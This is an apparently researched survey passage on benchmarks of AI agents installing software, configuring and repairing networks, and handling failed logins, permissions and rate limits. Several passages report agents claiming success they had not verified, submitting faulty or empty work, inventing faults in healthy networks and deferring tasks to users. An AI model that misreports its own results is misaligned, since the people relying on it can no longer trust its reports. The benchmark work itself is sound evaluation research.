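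The instructions were partly to blame, because they told agents to run "a simple smoke test" (a quick check that the software works at all) and not the full experiments. But they also said that the user would run experiments on the machine later and that any models and data had to be ready. A careful engineer would probably have started the real experiment and let it run for a minute or two, which is roughly what the verifier does.

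The verifier caught many failures only by checking for the experiment's own results. In 99 of the 181 failed runs, the general scan for crashes and missing libraries found nothing wrong. With that scan alone, the average pass rate across the five models would have been 68% instead of 29%.

Newer models still make this kind of mistake, as Gemini-3.8-Flash did when it submitted faulty inherited work unchanged in SWE-Residual.

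### Planting errors in the instructions

DeployBench tests whether the machine works at the end, but its researchers had to infer afterwards what went wrong. *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EnConda-Bench, a test that deliberately adds errors to documentation, so the researchers knew in advance what each agent should find. They collected working READMEs from 323 projects and had two models insert errors, such as a misspelled package name, steps in the wrong order or a claim that Python 3.6 is recent enough when the project requires 3.8. They discarded errors that did not break the installation. The final set has 4,201 faulty READMEs, most with one or two errors each, for a total of 9,471 errors.

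An agent has to identify each error, propose a fix and produce a script that installs the project. Kuang and colleagues score the diagnosis, the fix and the script separately. Planning has no score of its own, because they judge it together with execution by whether the script works. These are the results for Claude 4 Sonnet with no harness, with OpenHands and with Repo2Run, a harness built for setting up software:

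| Harness | Described the error correctly | Proposed a correct fix | Working installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 28.5% | 3.1% |
| OpenHands | 54.2% | 36.1% | 10.6% |
| Repo2Run | 52.2% | 47.3% | 22.9% |

Kuang and colleagues conclude that agents are fairly good at locating errors but struggle to fix them. The drop from the first column to the second supports this. With Repo2Run, the model described errors about as well as it did with OpenHands, but its share of correct fixes was 11 points higher and its share of working installations more than doubled.

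The drop from the second column to the third is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single README can contain several errors and the installation works only if the agent fixes all of them. An agent with a 47.3% chance of fixing each error would fix both errors in a README with two 22.4% of the time, almost exactly Repo2Run's success rate. Without a harness, the same calculation predicts about 8%, but the actual figure was 3.1%, so something else must have gone wrong too. Kuang and colleagues found that the model sometimes proposed the right fix but left it out of the final script, and sometimes introduced a new fault while editing.

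The models also reported many errors that weren't there. Without a harness, GPT-4.1 found 90.6% of the types of error present, but only 33.4% of the types it reported were correct. Acting on a false diagnosis can break a step that worked. The agents knew they were supposed to look for errors, which made errors easier to notice than in ordinary use. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models would very likely score much higher.

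### Installing one program to examine another

*Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) tests agents on a harder job, in which they must install a software analysis tool, build a separate program and run the tool on it. The tools look for faults in software or study how it behaves. The test, AnalysisBench, has 35 tasks, each pairing one of seven tools with one of ten open-source programs, such as the download tool curl. A task counts as solved only if the output contains real findings about the program, such as a warning that refers to one of its files.

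The researchers ran four models in four harnesses. RAG-Agent searches the web and then writes complete installation scripts, which it can revise but not debug one command at a time. Mini-SWE-Agent is a simple harness for programming tasks, and ExecutionAgent is for building projects and running their tests. Bouzenia and colleagues designed AnalysisAgent for this job. They ran every task three times and recorded how often the agent claimed success, then checked one of the three runs by hand. The table gives both figures for the two best models:

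| Harness | DeepSeek-V3.2: claimed / verified | Gemini-3-Flash: claimed / verified | Average verified, four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Agent | 49% / 3% | 93% / 23% | 10% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 100% / 57% | 87% / 63% | 37% |
| ExecutionAgent | 50% / 57% | 86% / 77% | 57% |
| AnalysisAgent | 94% / 91% | 97% / 94% | 79% |

With GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, Mini-SWE-Agent claimed success every time but achieved it in 9% of tasks. Some agents stopped after the analysis tool had printed its version number or help page. Others ran the tool on a tiny example file, or built the program but never analysed it. ExecutionAgent's verified success rate with DeepSeek-V3.2 is higher than its claimed rate because the two figures come from different sets of runs. The difference also shows how much results can vary between runs.

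One Mini-SWE-Agent run succeeded in analysing curl, but the agent did not recognise that it had succeeded. It wasted 17 of its 25 steps because several installation commands were blocking one another. The analysis eventually produced three warnings, but the agent then saw an outdated status message and concluded that its environment had broken.

Agents also struggled to find the cause of an error when a build printed thousands of lines of output. RAG-Agent used all 120 of its allowed attempts on one task trying different versions of Java and different build programs, but the problem was a missing C++ compiler. In other runs, agents did the steps in the wrong order, for example by starting the analysis before installing the tool. The resulting error pointed to a missing file, so they installed more software.

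AnalysisAgent addresses these problems in three ways. It makes the agent complete the stages in order, shortens long logs to the lines most likely to matter, and uses a second model call to check the evidence before accepting that the task is done. Bouzenia and colleagues tested it with DeepSeek-V3.2, removing one feature at a time. The full version solved 31 of the 35 tasks, compared with 24 without the final check, 21 without the stages and 18 with unshortened logs. Each figure comes from a single run through the tasks, so the ranking of the three features is uncertain, but all the drops are large.

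These results suggest that the harness matters a great deal, but it made little difference in *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026), a newer test of everyday computer tasks. The test ran 12 models in five harnesses, and the harnesses' average scores all fell between 42.9% and 45.2%. The choice of model mattered more, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of attempts. Both findings can be right, because the ShellBench harnesses include general-purpose products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, while AnalysisBench compares a harness built for the job with one that can't debug interactively. The newer models may also need less support.

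### Newer models and Terminal-Bench

Nobody appears to have published DeployBench, EnConda-Bench or AnalysisBench results for models released since mid-2026. The closest evidence for newer models comes from Terminal-Bench, the collection of command-line tasks that Recovery-Bench took its tasks from. Some involve configuring software, while others involve writing code, doing security work or training models.

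Terminal-Bench changes every few months, so a score means little without its version number. In *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on version 2.0, no agent reached 65% on the 89 tasks. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of them. The repairs raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code by 12.1%, so flaws in the tasks had evidently caused some of the earlier failures. Version 2.1 is now nearly solved. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 91.4% on it in *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently.

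Terminal-Bench 3.0 followed in July with 74 harder tasks, and Claude Fable 5's score dropped from 83.8% to 33.8%. In August, Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave agents eight hours per task. The same model scored 44.5% on this version, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a results page from one of the test's sponsors. Two of the eight tasks were removed because every recent model solved them every time, and two because models refused to do them.

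As of late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* listed Kimi K3.1 Pro first at 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. The benchmark has 66 tasks, so first and third place are about two tasks apart. Scores have risen very fast. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, scored 23.6% in Snorkel AI's results, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, scored 64.8% with the same harness and tasks.

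The best agents can therefore complete about two-thirds of a set of difficult command-line tasks without help, if they have plenty of time. Like any pass rate, this score doesn't show how much of that success involved recovering from errors. Snorkel AI also publishes results for a coding test intended to cover planning, execution, verification and recovery. GPT-6 Astra leads it with 47.6%, but this is also a single pass rate that doesn't measure recovery separately.

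A good score on Terminal-Bench also doesn't guarantee a good score on installing research software. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.42% in another independent ranking, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), but only 27.5% on DeployBench. The two evaluations used different harnesses and time limits, and Gemini may have lost time on DeployBench because it tended not to set a time limit for slow commands.

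Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks drawn from scientists' own work, is closer in subject to DeployBench. Claude Opus 5 led its first results with 30.0%. Snorkel AI now lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 63.3%. The tasks involve carrying out research on a computer, and installation is at most one part of them, but after gains this large, the best current models would likely score clearly above 51.0% on DeployBench.

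## Can agents configure and repair computer networks?

Unlike badly installed software, which usually crashes when someone runs it, a badly configured network can keep running while it sends traffic the wrong way or cuts off one office, without any device reporting an error. Network tasks therefore test whether agents look for failures they haven't been told about.

A router passes data toward its destination. It keeps a table of routes, each matching a range of addresses with the connection that leads there. Routers fill in most of their tables by exchanging messages under a routing protocol, such as RIP or OSPF within an organisation or BGP between organisations. Engineers control this process through a configuration file on each router, which sets its addresses, neighbours, filters and route preferences.

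A router rejects commands it cannot interpret, but it has no information about the network's overall purpose, so it will accept a valid command that blocks the wrong range of addresses. The effects of such a mistake may also appear several routers away, and only after the routers have exchanged new messages.

### A valid command that undid another

In one run of NetConfArena, a configuration test by Liu and colleagues, the agent had to control how traffic reached a router named Core, which was linked to two other routers, Aria and Brick. Traffic for one range of addresses had to arrive over the Brick link, so the agent wrote a rule that made the Aria link look longer for that range. It entered the rule in the wrong part of the configuration, and Core returned "Invalid input detected". The agent corrected the mistake on the next turn.

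The agent then added a rule for a different range of addresses to the same link. Core keeps only one such rule for each link and direction, so it replaced the first rule with the new one, without warning. The agent noticed only because it looked up Aria's routes and saw that traffic was still taking the direct link. It read Core's configuration, found that the first rule was gone, restored it and moved the second rule to another router.

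The silent failure lasted five turns, whereas the agent corrected each of its two rejected commands in one turn. It submitted a correct network on turn 19 of the 20 allowed.

### Partial credit and full passes

NetConfArena (August 2026) runs manufacturers' own router software in an emulator, a program that imitates the devices and the cables between them. An agent can read and change configurations, run diagnostic commands, wait for the routers to exchange messages, or submit its work. Liu and colleagues tested four models on all 480 tasks, with and without written reasoning, for 3,840 runs in total. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved, for example whether a router chose the required path. The score is the share of tests that succeed, and the agent passes the task only if all of them do.

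| Model | Written reasoning | Average score | Tasks passed | Commands rejected | Same action repeated | Ran out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 0.337 | 4.6% | 45.5% | 49.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.457 | 9.4% | 31.7% | 12.4% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 0.656 | 23.3% | 9.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 0.728 | 42.1% | 13.9% | 2.0% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 0.914 | 65.6% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 35.0% |
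| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | 0.933 | 79.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | No | 0.961 | 85.2% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Yes | 0.862 | 73.8% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 13.1% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning did best, with an average score of 0.961, but it passed only 85.2% of the tasks. The passed tasks contribute 0.852 to its average, so the other 0.109 comes from the 14.8% of tasks that it failed. It must have scored about 0.74 on average on those (0.109/0.148). Partial credit thus shows that the agent usually came close when it failed, but a network that meets three-quarters of its requirements may still be useless. For example, if the online shop's customers can load the website but the checkout cannot reach the bank, the shop cannot make sales even though most tests succeed.

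Even the 85.2% may be too high, because the tests check for unwanted effects only where the task explicitly forbids them. An agent could cut off an unrelated part of the network and still pass. But comparing the agent's configuration with a reference solution would be a worse measure, because there are many correct ways to configure a network. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed far more tasks when it reasoned in writing, yet its configurations resembled the reference solutions slightly less.

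The agents often could not tell whether they had finished. DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning submitted a correct network in 73.1% of runs. In another 12.1%, about half of the runs in which it reached the turn limit, it had a correct network but did not submit it. Qwen3-32B was more prone to submitting a faulty network, an error that is also common in software setup. It did so in 37.3% of runs without reasoning and 40.0% with it.

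### How the agents failed

Qwen3-8B without reasoning mostly got stuck. Nearly half of its commands produced an error, and about half of the time it repeated exactly what it had done on the turn before, which the DeepSeek models almost never did. They used 52–59% of their actions to check the network (not counting reading configurations and submitting), whereas Qwen3-8B used a much larger share of its actions to change it. This difference doesn't show that checking leads to success, because a model whose commands work the first time also has more turns left for checking.

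Liu and colleagues read through failed trajectories and found four types of failure:

- **Missing knowledge.** One agent had to combine several RIP routes into a summary. It used a workaround from other protocols instead of RIP's own command.
- **Hesitation.** One agent kept checking its BGP connections but never finished setting them up.
- **Changing the task.** One agent replaced the addresses in the task with a scheme of its own. The result was consistent, but it was the wrong network.
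- **Giving up.** Some agents submitted their work as soon as they got an unexpected response.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave up in this way only when it reasoned in writing. NetConfArena allows one action per turn, but the model sometimes wrote several at once. When the harness returned an error, the model submitted the task without having configured anything. These empty submissions ended 7.9% of its runs and account for much of the drop in its pass rate from 85.2% to 73.8%. This must be one of the easiest errors in the test to fix, since the agent only had to send its actions one at a time.

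Results also varied between versions of the same task that differed only in details such as addresses. In a typical model setting, these differences accounted for more than half of the variation in scores. Some of that is probably chance, because a model can act differently on an identical task. Either way, one success is weak evidence that the agent will succeed on a nearly identical network.

None of the four models is among the strongest available in late 2026, so the test is better evidence of how agents fail than of how often the best ones fail.

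### Repairs that break something else

A repair to a working network can cause new damage. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) measures this with Cornetto, a test built from 231 faulty configurations of networks with 20 to 754 routers. Each configuration has one to eight faults, such as a filter that denies traffic it should permit, two routers with the same address, or a link whose routing cost is set so high that traffic avoids it. The faults change 0.44% of the configuration lines on average, but the worst break half of the network's requirements.

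A requirement might be that traffic from a certain router can reach a certain range of addresses, or that it must pass through a particular router on the way. Protogeros and colleagues derived these requirements from the working version of each network using Batfish, a program that uses the configuration files to calculate where each router would send traffic. After each repair, they reran the calculation and counted the broken requirements that the repair restored ($F$), those it left broken ($U$), and those it newly broke ($R$).

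$$\text{fix score} = \frac{F}{F+U+R} \qquad\qquad \text{regression rate} = \frac{R}{F+U+R}$$

Suppose a fault breaks 10 requirements. An agent's repair restores 7 of them but also breaks 2 that were healthy. The fix score is 7/12, or 58%, and the regression rate is 2/12, or 17%. New damage also lowers the fix score, which would have been 7/10 without the two regressions. A repair scores 100% only if it restores everything and breaks nothing, and Cornetto counts only such repairs as successful.

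The regression rate compares the new damage from a repair with the size of the problem, so a rate of 17% does not mean that the repair broke 17% of the network. The average Cornetto network has about 12,700 requirements. Two broken requirements would be a tiny fraction of these, but they could include the shop's connection to its bank.

Protogeros and colleagues tested nine models in April 2026, but not as agents. Each model received the faulty files and the list of broken requirements and had to propose a repair without seeing its effects. GPT-5.2 had the highest fix score at 57.8%, with a regression rate of 8.6%. Claude 4.5 Opus proposed more cautious repairs, with a fix score of 44.2% and a regression rate of 3.5%. Yet the two models completely repaired almost the same share of networks (25.5% and 24.3%). GPT-5.2's lead came almost entirely from partial repairs, so a ranking by fix score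 would exaggerate the difference between them.

Models often stopped after finding only some of the faults. As the number of faults rose, they identified a much smaller share of them, although the faults they reported were slightly more likely to be real. They also did better with the whole network's files than with only the faulty ones, probably because many settings, such as duplicate addresses, are wrong only in relation to settings in another router's file.

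### Giving the agent a verifier

Two months later, *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) adapted Cornetto to test agents. The agents have up to 30 steps to open individual files, edit them and inspect the edited versions. This setup alone raised GPT-5 mini's fix score from 33.9% to 45.2% and lowered its regression rate from 13.3% to 4.4%.

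Some agents also had a verifier. It runs the Batfish calculation whenever the agent asks and lists which requirements the agent has restored, left broken or newly broken. If an edit does harm, the agent can undo everything since the last good check. Asadli and colleagues tried the verifier with two models:

| Setup | GPT-5 mini: fix score / regression rate | Qwen3.5-9B: fix score / regression rate |
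|---|---|---|
| Agent opens files as needed, no verifier | 45.2% / 4.4% | 18.6% / 5.6% |
| Agent opens files as needed, with verifier | 40.8% / 1.3% | 20.0% / 2.9% |
| Agent gets all files at the start, with verifier | 49.1% / 1.3% | 14.8% / 8.3% |

The verifier reduced regressions for both models. It slightly raised Qwen3.5-9B's fix score but lowered GPT-5 mini's by 4.4 points. Asadli and colleagues suggest that the extra checks made GPT-5 mini edit more cautiously. A shortage of steps is a less likely explanation, because GPT-5 mini with the verifier scored 42.7% when allowed 20 steps and 40.8% when allowed 30. More steps should not make an agent worse, so that small drop is probably due to chance, and some of the 4.4-point drop may be too.

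GPT-5 mini did best when it had the verifier and all the files from the start, so being cautious does not necessarily lead to fewer repairs. The same setup worsened the results of Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model that probably could not pick out the few relevant lines among thousands.

This verifier gives the agent an unusual amount of help, because it is the program that grades the final repair and it has the full list of requirements, which the operators of a real network would first have to write down. Even so, GPT-5 mini's fix score stayed below 50%. The model could find out exactly which requirements were still unmet, but it often could not find the settings that caused the failures.

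Asadli and colleagues tested only four models as agents, all smaller or weaker than the leading ones. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus were not among them, so it is unclear how much these tools would help a model that already does better without them.

### Noticing a fault without finding its cause

Agents in Cornetto do not have to notice the fault, because they can look up the broken requirements. In NIKA, a test by Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting*, the agent examines a running network and has to decide whether anything is wrong, which device is responsible and what the cause is. It does not repair anything. Three models each attempted 150 incidents twice:

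| Model | Detected a fault | Located it | Identified the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-OSS:20B | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5 detected about nine faults in ten but could explain only a little over half. It located 97% of failed links, which have obvious symptoms, but only 58% of faults involving overload. In those cases it tended to give a vague diagnosis, such as an unstable link, even when error counts indicated something more specific. Agents detected faults about as often in larger networks as in small ones but had more trouble locating them, since there were more devices to suspect.

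A system built for one company's network can do much better. Wang and colleagues report that BiAn, which Alibaba uses to advise its engineers, located the faulty device in 95.5% of 357 incidents. BiAn draws on records of past incidents, so the faults it diagnoses are more familiar.

NIKA's detection figures need some care because every incident is supposed to contain a fault, so an agent that always answered "yes" would score 100%. Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026), in *SADE*, found that NIKA's fault injection sometimes failed unnoticed, leaving incidents with no fault. In 39 of their development runs, a judge model gave their agent the lowest mark, 1 out of 5, in 17 runs and the highest in 19. After they made sure that each fault was present, the agent got a 5 in all 39. Those runs may not be typical, but other agents have probably also lost marks for correctly finding nothing wrong.

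Real faults can be just as hard to see. In one of NIKA's data-centre networks, a filter on one router was discarding BGP messages, so the router could not exchange routes with its neighbours. Test messages still got through on all 70 paths without loss because the network had spare routes. Tseng and colleagues' agent, SADE, follows a fixed procedure that continues to deeper checks when the first ones find nothing. It listed the filters on every device and found the fault. Two agents without the procedure did not diagnose it.

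Some agents ran out of turns while still investigating. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, submitted no diagnosis in 15.3% of 523 incidents when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6. SADE, which uses the same model but has a rule to submit once the evidence matches a known fault, submitted no diagnosis in 4.2% of its runs.

### Complaints about faults that do not exist

An engineer often starts from a user's complaint, and the user may be mistaken. For *FaulT-Bench*, published in August, Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 complaints about eight emulated networks. This time they checked before each run that the fault was present. The complaint is accurate in 80 cases, blames the wrong device in 24, and blames the wrong cause in another 24. In the remaining 72, the network is healthy.

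The tests covered SADE and Claude Code, both running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a simpler agent running GPT-5. A judge model compared each diagnosis with the correct answer and scored it from 0 to 1, based mostly on correctness and partly on the explanation. The agents averaged 0.932 when the complaint was accurate, 0.957 when the user blamed the wrong device and 0.911 when the user gave the wrong cause. Users' mistakes did little harm in these cases because a real fault leaves evidence, which the agents followed.

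On healthy networks, the average fell to 0.820. The agents usually disproved the user's claim but then kept looking until they found a harmless peculiarity to present as the cause. Among runs that produced an answer, SADE reported a nonexistent fault in 24%, the GPT-5 agent in 16% and Claude Code in 11%. SADE's procedure helps it find real faults, but may also give it more things to suspect.

Tseng and colleagues then rewrote the 72 false complaints in different styles, leaving the healthy networks unchanged:

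| Style of the false complaint | Average score | Reported a fault | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 0.820 | 17% | 5% |
| Non-technical, certain of the cause | 0.820 | 16% | 9% |
| Non-technical, unsure of the cause | 0.638 | 35% | 19% |
| Non-technical, unsure, no device names or addresses | 0.497 | 47% | 22% |

Vague complaints caused agents far more trouble than confident but mistaken ones. If a user insists that a particular connection keeps dropping, the agent can test it and find that it works, but no single test can show whether the internet "keeps hiccuping". Claude Code had the most difficulty with the vaguest complaints. It gave no answer in 49% of runs, and 74% of the answers it did give reported a fault that did not exist.

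These agents only recommended repairs. If they had been allowed to make the repairs, they would have changed healthy devices and risked causing the regressions that Cornetto measures.

Newer models still seem to report faults in healthy networks. *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* (Hè and Apostolaki, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, the most recent models in any of these studies, on 96 faults and 40 healthy cases in an emulated network of 1,191 devices. Without special tools, the models reported a fault in almost every healthy case. This false-alarm rate is much higher than in FaulT-Bench, whose networks have at most 32 devices, perhaps because larger networks contain more oddities that can be mistaken for faults.

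GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.672 for locating real faults, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing faulty devices and blaming healthy ones. Its score rose to 0.757 when it could query a logical model of the network instead of working out every consequence itself. This tool also cut false alarms by a factor of two to three. Hè and Apostolaki, who designed the tool, describe the results as preliminary.

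Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, which scored nearly three times as high as Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Current agents may have improved as much at network repair, but these tests have no results for them yet.

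## What do agents do when a login, a permission or a call to an online service fails?

An agent can inspect every router in a network it manages, but it sees only what an online service sends back, because the service usually belongs to another company. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) classifies 1,196 records of failures from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and attributes 315 of them to an outside service or tool. The records cover only problems that someone reported, so these counts are not failure rates.

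### What the agent can see

An online service answers each request with a three-digit status code, usually along with a short message. Without the message, an agent can work out the cause of some failures much more easily than others:

| Failure | Usual code | What went wrong | What the agent can see for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed request | 400 | Part of the call is wrong or missing | The faulty call, which it wrote |
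| Expired session | 401 | The service has no valid login for the agent | That it logged in earlier, but not that the login has lapsed |
| Refused permission | 403 | The login is valid but does not allow this action | Nothing wrong with its call or its login |
| Rate limit | 429 | The service has received too many requests | Its own recent calls, but not the limit |

An agent can see the fault directly only when its request is malformed. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that agents use to call the tools of outside services. Its *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* sets out a change that gives the model the details of a bad call so that it can correct the call itself.

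The error codes 401 and 403 are easy to confuse. According to MDN's *401 Unauthorized*, part of a reference work for web developers, a 403 means that the credentials are valid but don't give sufficient permission. An agent that gets a 401 can log in again if it has the password, but according to MDN's *403 Forbidden*, logging in again makes no difference after a 403. The usual response to a 429 (too many requests) is to wait and resend the same request, but an agent that can only make tool calls may have no way to wait.

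### Messages written for human developers

Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular MCP servers, the programs that offer a service's tools to agents. Many of these servers are thin layers over interfaces built for human programmers, and their error messages are written for programmers too. One message, "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth", gives a command to type into a terminal. A coding agent can run it, but an agent in a chat application may only be able to call its servers' tools.

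Of the 3,001 messages, 949 recommend a next step. Half of these steps (477) are right only under conditions that the server cannot check, such as whether the caller has a terminal. The problem is worst for logins, since 62 of the 67 next steps in messages about credentials call for a terminal command, a configuration change or a visit to a web page. In 12 of those 62 cases, the server also had a tool that could have made the repair. In the other 50, an agent with only the server's tools probably could do no better than ask the user for help.

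For rate limits, 20 of the 30 next steps are to wait and retry, and none specifies which call to repeat. OpenAI's Codex agents did the labelling using written rules, so the counts may be slightly off.

### Seven failures and six messages

Xu and Wu then tested how the wording of an error message affects recovery. Like Kraishan, they used tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. They built 168 scenarios, 24 for each of seven failures. In each, they replayed the correct calls up to a point, substituted a call that fails and saved the state of the simulated services. The agent then received an error message and continued until it ended its turn or had made eight tool calls. It had no terminal, browser or clock. A run counted as recovered only if every service ended in the state that the correct calls would have produced.

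Each scenario had six possible messages. The shortest was "Operation failed." Another gave the cause, for instance that the support-ticket service had no logged-in session. The other four added a next step to the cause. In the ticket scenario, two of these steps were correct ("Please re-authorize to continue." and "Call ticket_login first."), one named a tool that would not help ("Call close_ticket first.") and one was the Reddit command, which the agent could not run. Five OpenAI models tried every combination three times in late September 2026, for 15,120 runs. This table shows their average recovery:

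| Failure | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Correct step, first wording | Correct step, second wording | Unhelpful tool | Impossible step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83% | 79% | 82% | 82% | 81% | 81% |
| Wrong tool | 80% | 81% | 82% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Missing field | 86% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 87% | 86% |
| Missing resource | 98% | 98% | 97% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Expired login | 61% | 82% | 84% | 84% | 81% | 45% |
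| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 28% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Rate limit | 59% | 5% | 6% | 88% | 66% | 8% |

In the first four rows, the fault is in the call itself, and agents recovered about as often after the message "Operation failed." as after a full explanation. Some of these faults were easy to spot, such as a resource with the identifier -999999. Xu and Wu also planted the faulty calls themselves. An agent that writes a bad call itself may have misunderstood something, and the same misunderstanding could make the call harder to fix.

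### Expired logins

When a login expired and the message gave only the cause, agents recovered in 82% of runs. They called the login tool with the credentials they had used earlier in the conversation, then repeated the failed call. Adding the terminal command to the message lowered the recovery rate to 45%.

Xu and Wu tried two remedies. The first, which is available to whoever runs the server, was to replace the command in the server's message with the name of the login tool. The second was for whoever runs the agent, who usually can't change the server's messages but can filter them. Xu and Wu had the small model GPT-6 Luna delete every sentence that recommended a next step before the agent saw the message.

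| Model | Cause only | With terminal command | With login tool named | Command filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 57% | 89% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 46% | 82% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 6% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 57% | 88% | 85% |
| Average | 82% | 45% | 84% | 82% |

GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the five models, lost by far the most. With the command in the message, it averaged 0.6 tool calls per run. In 48 of the 68 runs where it repaired nothing, it left the problem to the user, for example by asking them to sign in, even though it had a login tool.

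Both remedies undid the damage, and the filter did no measurable harm when it deleted a correct step. Running it on all 949 survey messages that recommend a step cost $0.09. In 764 of those messages, the step can be separated from the cause. The filter removed the step from 752 of them but left the rest of the text unchanged in only 548. It would also be a poor choice for permissions and rate limits, where agents that know only the cause almost never recover.

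### Rate limits and refused permissions

When agents hit a rate limit, they recovered in 59% of runs if the error message was just "Operation failed.", but in only 5% if it explained that they had reached a limit. With GitHub's wording, "Wait before retrying.", they recovered in 6%. Naming the call to repeat, as in "Wait a few seconds and call place_order again", raised recovery to 88% and added about one tool call. Even when the message named the wrong tool, agents recovered in 66% of runs, because they repeated the failed call anyway.

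The agents that stopped may have been right to, since they had no way to wait and a real service that has just refused a request for coming too soon may well refuse an immediate retry. In the experiment, however, an immediate retry always succeeded, so ignoring the limit was the best policy. The 88% figure is good evidence that agents will repeat a call when a message names it, but weaker evidence that they would get past a real rate limit.

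*ReliabilityBench* also suggests that agents give up too easily when they hit rate limits. Its agents passed 93.75% of runs with rate limits and 98.75% of runs with timeouts, and those that failed on a rate limit tended to abandon the task. But there were only 80 runs of each kind, so the difference is only four runs.

The permission results are even harder to interpret. Agents recovered only when the error message recommended logging in again, and recovery reached 53% when it named the login tool. In this simulation a new login restores the permission, but a 403 normally means that logging in again won't help. An agent that followed the standard would stop, and Xu and Wu acknowledge that the standard supports stopping after both a 403 and a 429. A later section covers when stopping is the right choice.

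### Do newer models take instructions too literally?

Xu and Wu call the failure with the terminal command "literal compliance". They say the agent treats the recommended step as the only fix, finds that it cannot carry it out, and gives up, even though it could fix the problem with its own tools. They think newer models are more prone to this because they follow written instructions more closely.

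The developers' advice fits this account. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes Astra as better at following instructions than earlier models and more sensitive to text in the files it reads. In *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, on OpenAI's developer blog, Provencher warns that guidance that helps the smaller GPT-6 models may constrain Astra too much. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5.

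The experiment only partly supports the account. The command lowered GPT-5.5's score by 18 points, GPT-5.6 Sol's by 35, GPT-6 Sol's by 39 and GPT-6 Astra's by 69. But GPT-6 Luna, also from the newest generation, lost only 26, so newness alone doesn't explain the larger drops. The two Sol models are a generation apart and lost nearly the same amount. Most of the apparent trend therefore comes from Astra. Its drop is clearly larger than GPT-5.5's, by 51 points (95% interval 29 to 72), but one model is not enough to tell whether size, training or something else is responsible.

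Not all bad advice hurt the agents. When they were told "Call close_ticket first.", they recovered from expired logins 81% of the time, almost the same as when they were told only the cause. An agent that tries the wrong tool gets another result to react to and can still log in afterwards, while an agent told to run a command it cannot run has nothing to try.

Astra may also be quicker to hand work back to the user. OpenAI says it is more likely than earlier models to ask the user a question, and that it sometimes stops when the user would have wanted it to continue. This can't be the whole explanation, because Astra didn't stop more often than the other models in every condition. When given only the cause, it recovered from expired logins about as often as GPT-5.5, and after "Wait before retrying." it had the highest recovery rate of the five models, though that was just 11%. More likely,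 Astra took the command to mean that a person should log in, and it deferred to that person more readily than the other models did. OpenAI recommends a prompt that encourages Astra to finish tasks. Repeating the experiment with that prompt would help show how much of the loss comes from hesitancy.

Another complication is that the command starts a program for Reddit, whereas the failed call in the example was to a ticket service. A careful human would find that message strange, and a model trained to distrust commands in tool results has some reason to stop and report it. The test would have been fairer if the command had matched the service.

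All five models come from OpenAI, but *ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) offers limited evidence of a similar weakness in a Google model. It gave agents a plan to follow and simulated tools that worked 80% of the time. When errors were added to the plan, such as missing steps or the wrong tools, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 60.1% to 20.0%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 67.7% to 62.2%. Both models are old, though, and an agent has better reason to trust a plan in its instructions than advice in an error message.

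### Finding another route

In Xu and Wu's scenarios, the agent could get the failed service working again. Sometimes a service is permanently unavailable, and the agent has to reach its goal another way.

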